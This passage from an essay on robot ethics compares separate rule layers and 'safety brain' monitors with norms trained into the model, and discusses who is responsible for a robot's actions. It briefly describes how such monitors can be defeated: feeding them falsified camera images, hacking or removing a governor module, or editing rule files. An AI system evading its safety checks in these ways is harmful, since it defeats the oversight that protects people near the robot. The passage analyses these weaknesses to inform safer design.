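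Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, discuss a similar choice through Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, whose narrator is a security robot that has hacked its own "governor module". If a governor is separate from the decision-making software and only approves or rejects its suggestions, someone may be able to remove it and leave the rest working. Removing a governor that is integral to how the robot thinks would stop the robot from thinking at all. However, the integral design may need much more computing power, because the robot would assess possible actions ethically before considering anything else.

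A rule base built into the robot's substrate would also be harder to amend. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes the substrate as a part of the robot that nobody can remove or modify. Engineers could make the checking mechanism permanent but leave the text of some rules open to change. A hospital could then still adapt its robots, and thieves could edit those rules but could not bypass the check.

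Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a guarded module that runs on separate hardware from the robot's main model. It would check each of the main model's instructions against a constitution before the instruction reached the body, and it would also check what the robot tells its user. Someone who manipulated the main model into producing a dangerous plan, or took over the remote controls, would still have to get past the safety brain.

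They did not build the whole system, but they tested a second check of this kind on published examples of attacks that trick robots into harmful acts. With some constitutions, the model judged every example correctly. They stress that the design works only if the safety brain's inputs, including the camera images, are trustworthy. An attacker who can replace those images does not need to break into the safety brain, because it will approve a dangerous action if the scene looks harmless.

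### When the rule layer uses the controller's eyes

Even without an attacker, a separate layer will repeat the controller's mistakes if it uses the controller's information. In Bremner and colleagues' design, the controller sends its proposed tasks and sensor data to the Ethical Layer. In the experiments, the same four cameras supplied data for both the robots' navigation and the layer's predictions. If the cameras had placed the dangerous object half a metre from its true position, both the controller and the layer would have used the wrong position.

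Suppose that a controller fails to notice 100 out of 1,000 dangers, and that it avoids the ones it notices. A rule layer that is just as good at noticing dangers could prevent most of the remaining harm or none of it, depending on where its information comes from:

| Information used by the rule layer | Dangers that both miss |
|---|---|
| The same world model as the controller | 100 |
| Its own sensors, with half of each system's misses due to a shared cause such as darkness | About 53 |
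| Its own sensors, with independent errors | 10 |

Adding more rules would not change the top row, because the layer would apply them to the same false description. But a second sensor can help even if both systems use the same rule. Factory cells benefit in this way when a laser scanner stops an arm without relying on the arm's own software. The Cruise car had a reasonable rule for what to do after a collision, but it needed a better way to detect that a woman was underneath it.

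Separate perception has drawbacks besides the price of the sensors. If each system raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless cases, and the robot stops whenever either does, it could stop in nearly 4% of them. The two systems may also make the same mistakes. Two cameras from different manufacturers are both useless in the dark, and two copies of one foundation model are likely to miss the same things even if they receive different images. A camera would usually have fewer failures in common with a radar or a pressure sensor than with another camera.

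A separate check can still catch some mistakes even if it shares the controller's perception. For example, the camera images already gave Grover's model the information it needed, so asking it directly about the danger would probably have stopped it. Engineers therefore need to know why their robot fails before they decide what to separate. A separate check may be enough if the robot detects the danger but goes ahead anyway. If it doesn't detect the danger, it needs other sensors or a better model.

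### Training the norms into the model

In a rival design, developers train the norms into the model itself, with no separate rule layer, and rely on the model's judgement. Anthropic explains its reasons for taking this approach with its Claude language models in the constitution it published for them in January 2026. The company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate, but argues that they cannot anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly where they do not serve their purpose.

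Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it unintended lessons. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. The constitution does include a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because Anthropic thinks reliable refusal in these cases is worth an occasional bad result. Anyone can read these prohibitions, but they are also trained into the model, so they are not an external rule base.

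The main doubt about this design is whether a model will apply what it has learned in situations unlike its training. Anthropic wrote its constitution for language models, and it doesn't show how well a trained norm would work in a robot's control loop. Grover's experiment suggests that going from conversation to control is a large step. A manufacturer that relied on trained norms would have to test them both in conversation and while the robot was moving things.

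Trained norms have some advantages over a rule layer. The model can use them while forming a plan, so it may never propose the dangerous action. There is also no separate file for a thief to delete, although someone with access to the model could retrain it. But an owner who reads the published constitution cannot tell how much of it the model has learned. A hospital also could not use training to add a rule about one of its doors. It would have to put the rule in the model's instructions or in a separate store, so even a robot with well-trained norms would need somewhere to keep local rules.

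### Who answers for what the robot does

If a robot follows rules that people wrote, it seems natural to hold those people responsible for the result. Hew (2014) defends this view in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, using the example of a mousetrap. A mousetrap follows a rule that came entirely from the people who designed, built and set it, so they bear all the responsibility and nobody praises or blames the trap.

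Hew extends this to more complicated machines by tracing their rules back through any other machines that supplied them. If every such chain ends with people outside the system after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent and those people are responsible for it. The number of steps makes no difference. If people build a machine that builds another machine that builds a mousetrap, the mousetrap is still not a moral agent and the people are still responsible for it.

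By this test, separating the rules from the controller does not change whether people are responsible. Hew finds that machines that learn also fail the test. They may change their own behaviour, but they do so by a fixed learning procedure that a programmer supplied. A neural network may one day supply its own rules, but Hew does not count a network as doing so if its settings come from training by people. The makers of a robot with trained-in norms are therefore just as responsible as the people who write a rule base.

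Andreas Matthias, who also criticised the ethical governor, argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because it seems unjust to blame designers or operators for behaviour that nobody could have predicted. Hew accepts that such machines can be unpredictable, but replies that whoever chose to build or use one should bear some of the responsibility for that choice. This reply is persuasive when a company sells a household robot knowing that it will sometimes misread a scene, but it is harder to apply to an owner who had no way of knowing.

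A critic could also ask why people pass Hew's test, since they get many of their rules from parents and teachers. Hew answers that an adult of sound mind helps supply their own rules. That fits how we usually treat adults, but Hew assumes it rather than arguing for it. The conclusion about robots is less vulnerable, because few people would want to blame today's robots instead of their makers.

Hew leaves open how people should divide the responsibility among themselves, and a separate rule base can help them do so. Suppose the guest eats the peanuts and becomes ill. The records might show that the owner had deleted the rule about food, that the rule was there but nobody had entered the allergy, or that both were in place but the camera software mistook the peanuts for chickpeas. Each finding would suggest that different people were responsible. These cases could be very hard to tell apart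 without separate rules and a record of the robot's beliefs.

Manufacturers could also use the separation to shift blame. If owners can edit the rules, the company may hold them responsible for every gap, including gaps that only an engineer would have noticed. Suppose an owner wrote "do not serve peanuts to Anna" and the robot served her satay sauce. The company could say that the rule did not mention sauce. The owner could reply that any adult would have understood that the rule covered satay sauce, and that the company had sold the robot as one that would understand this too.
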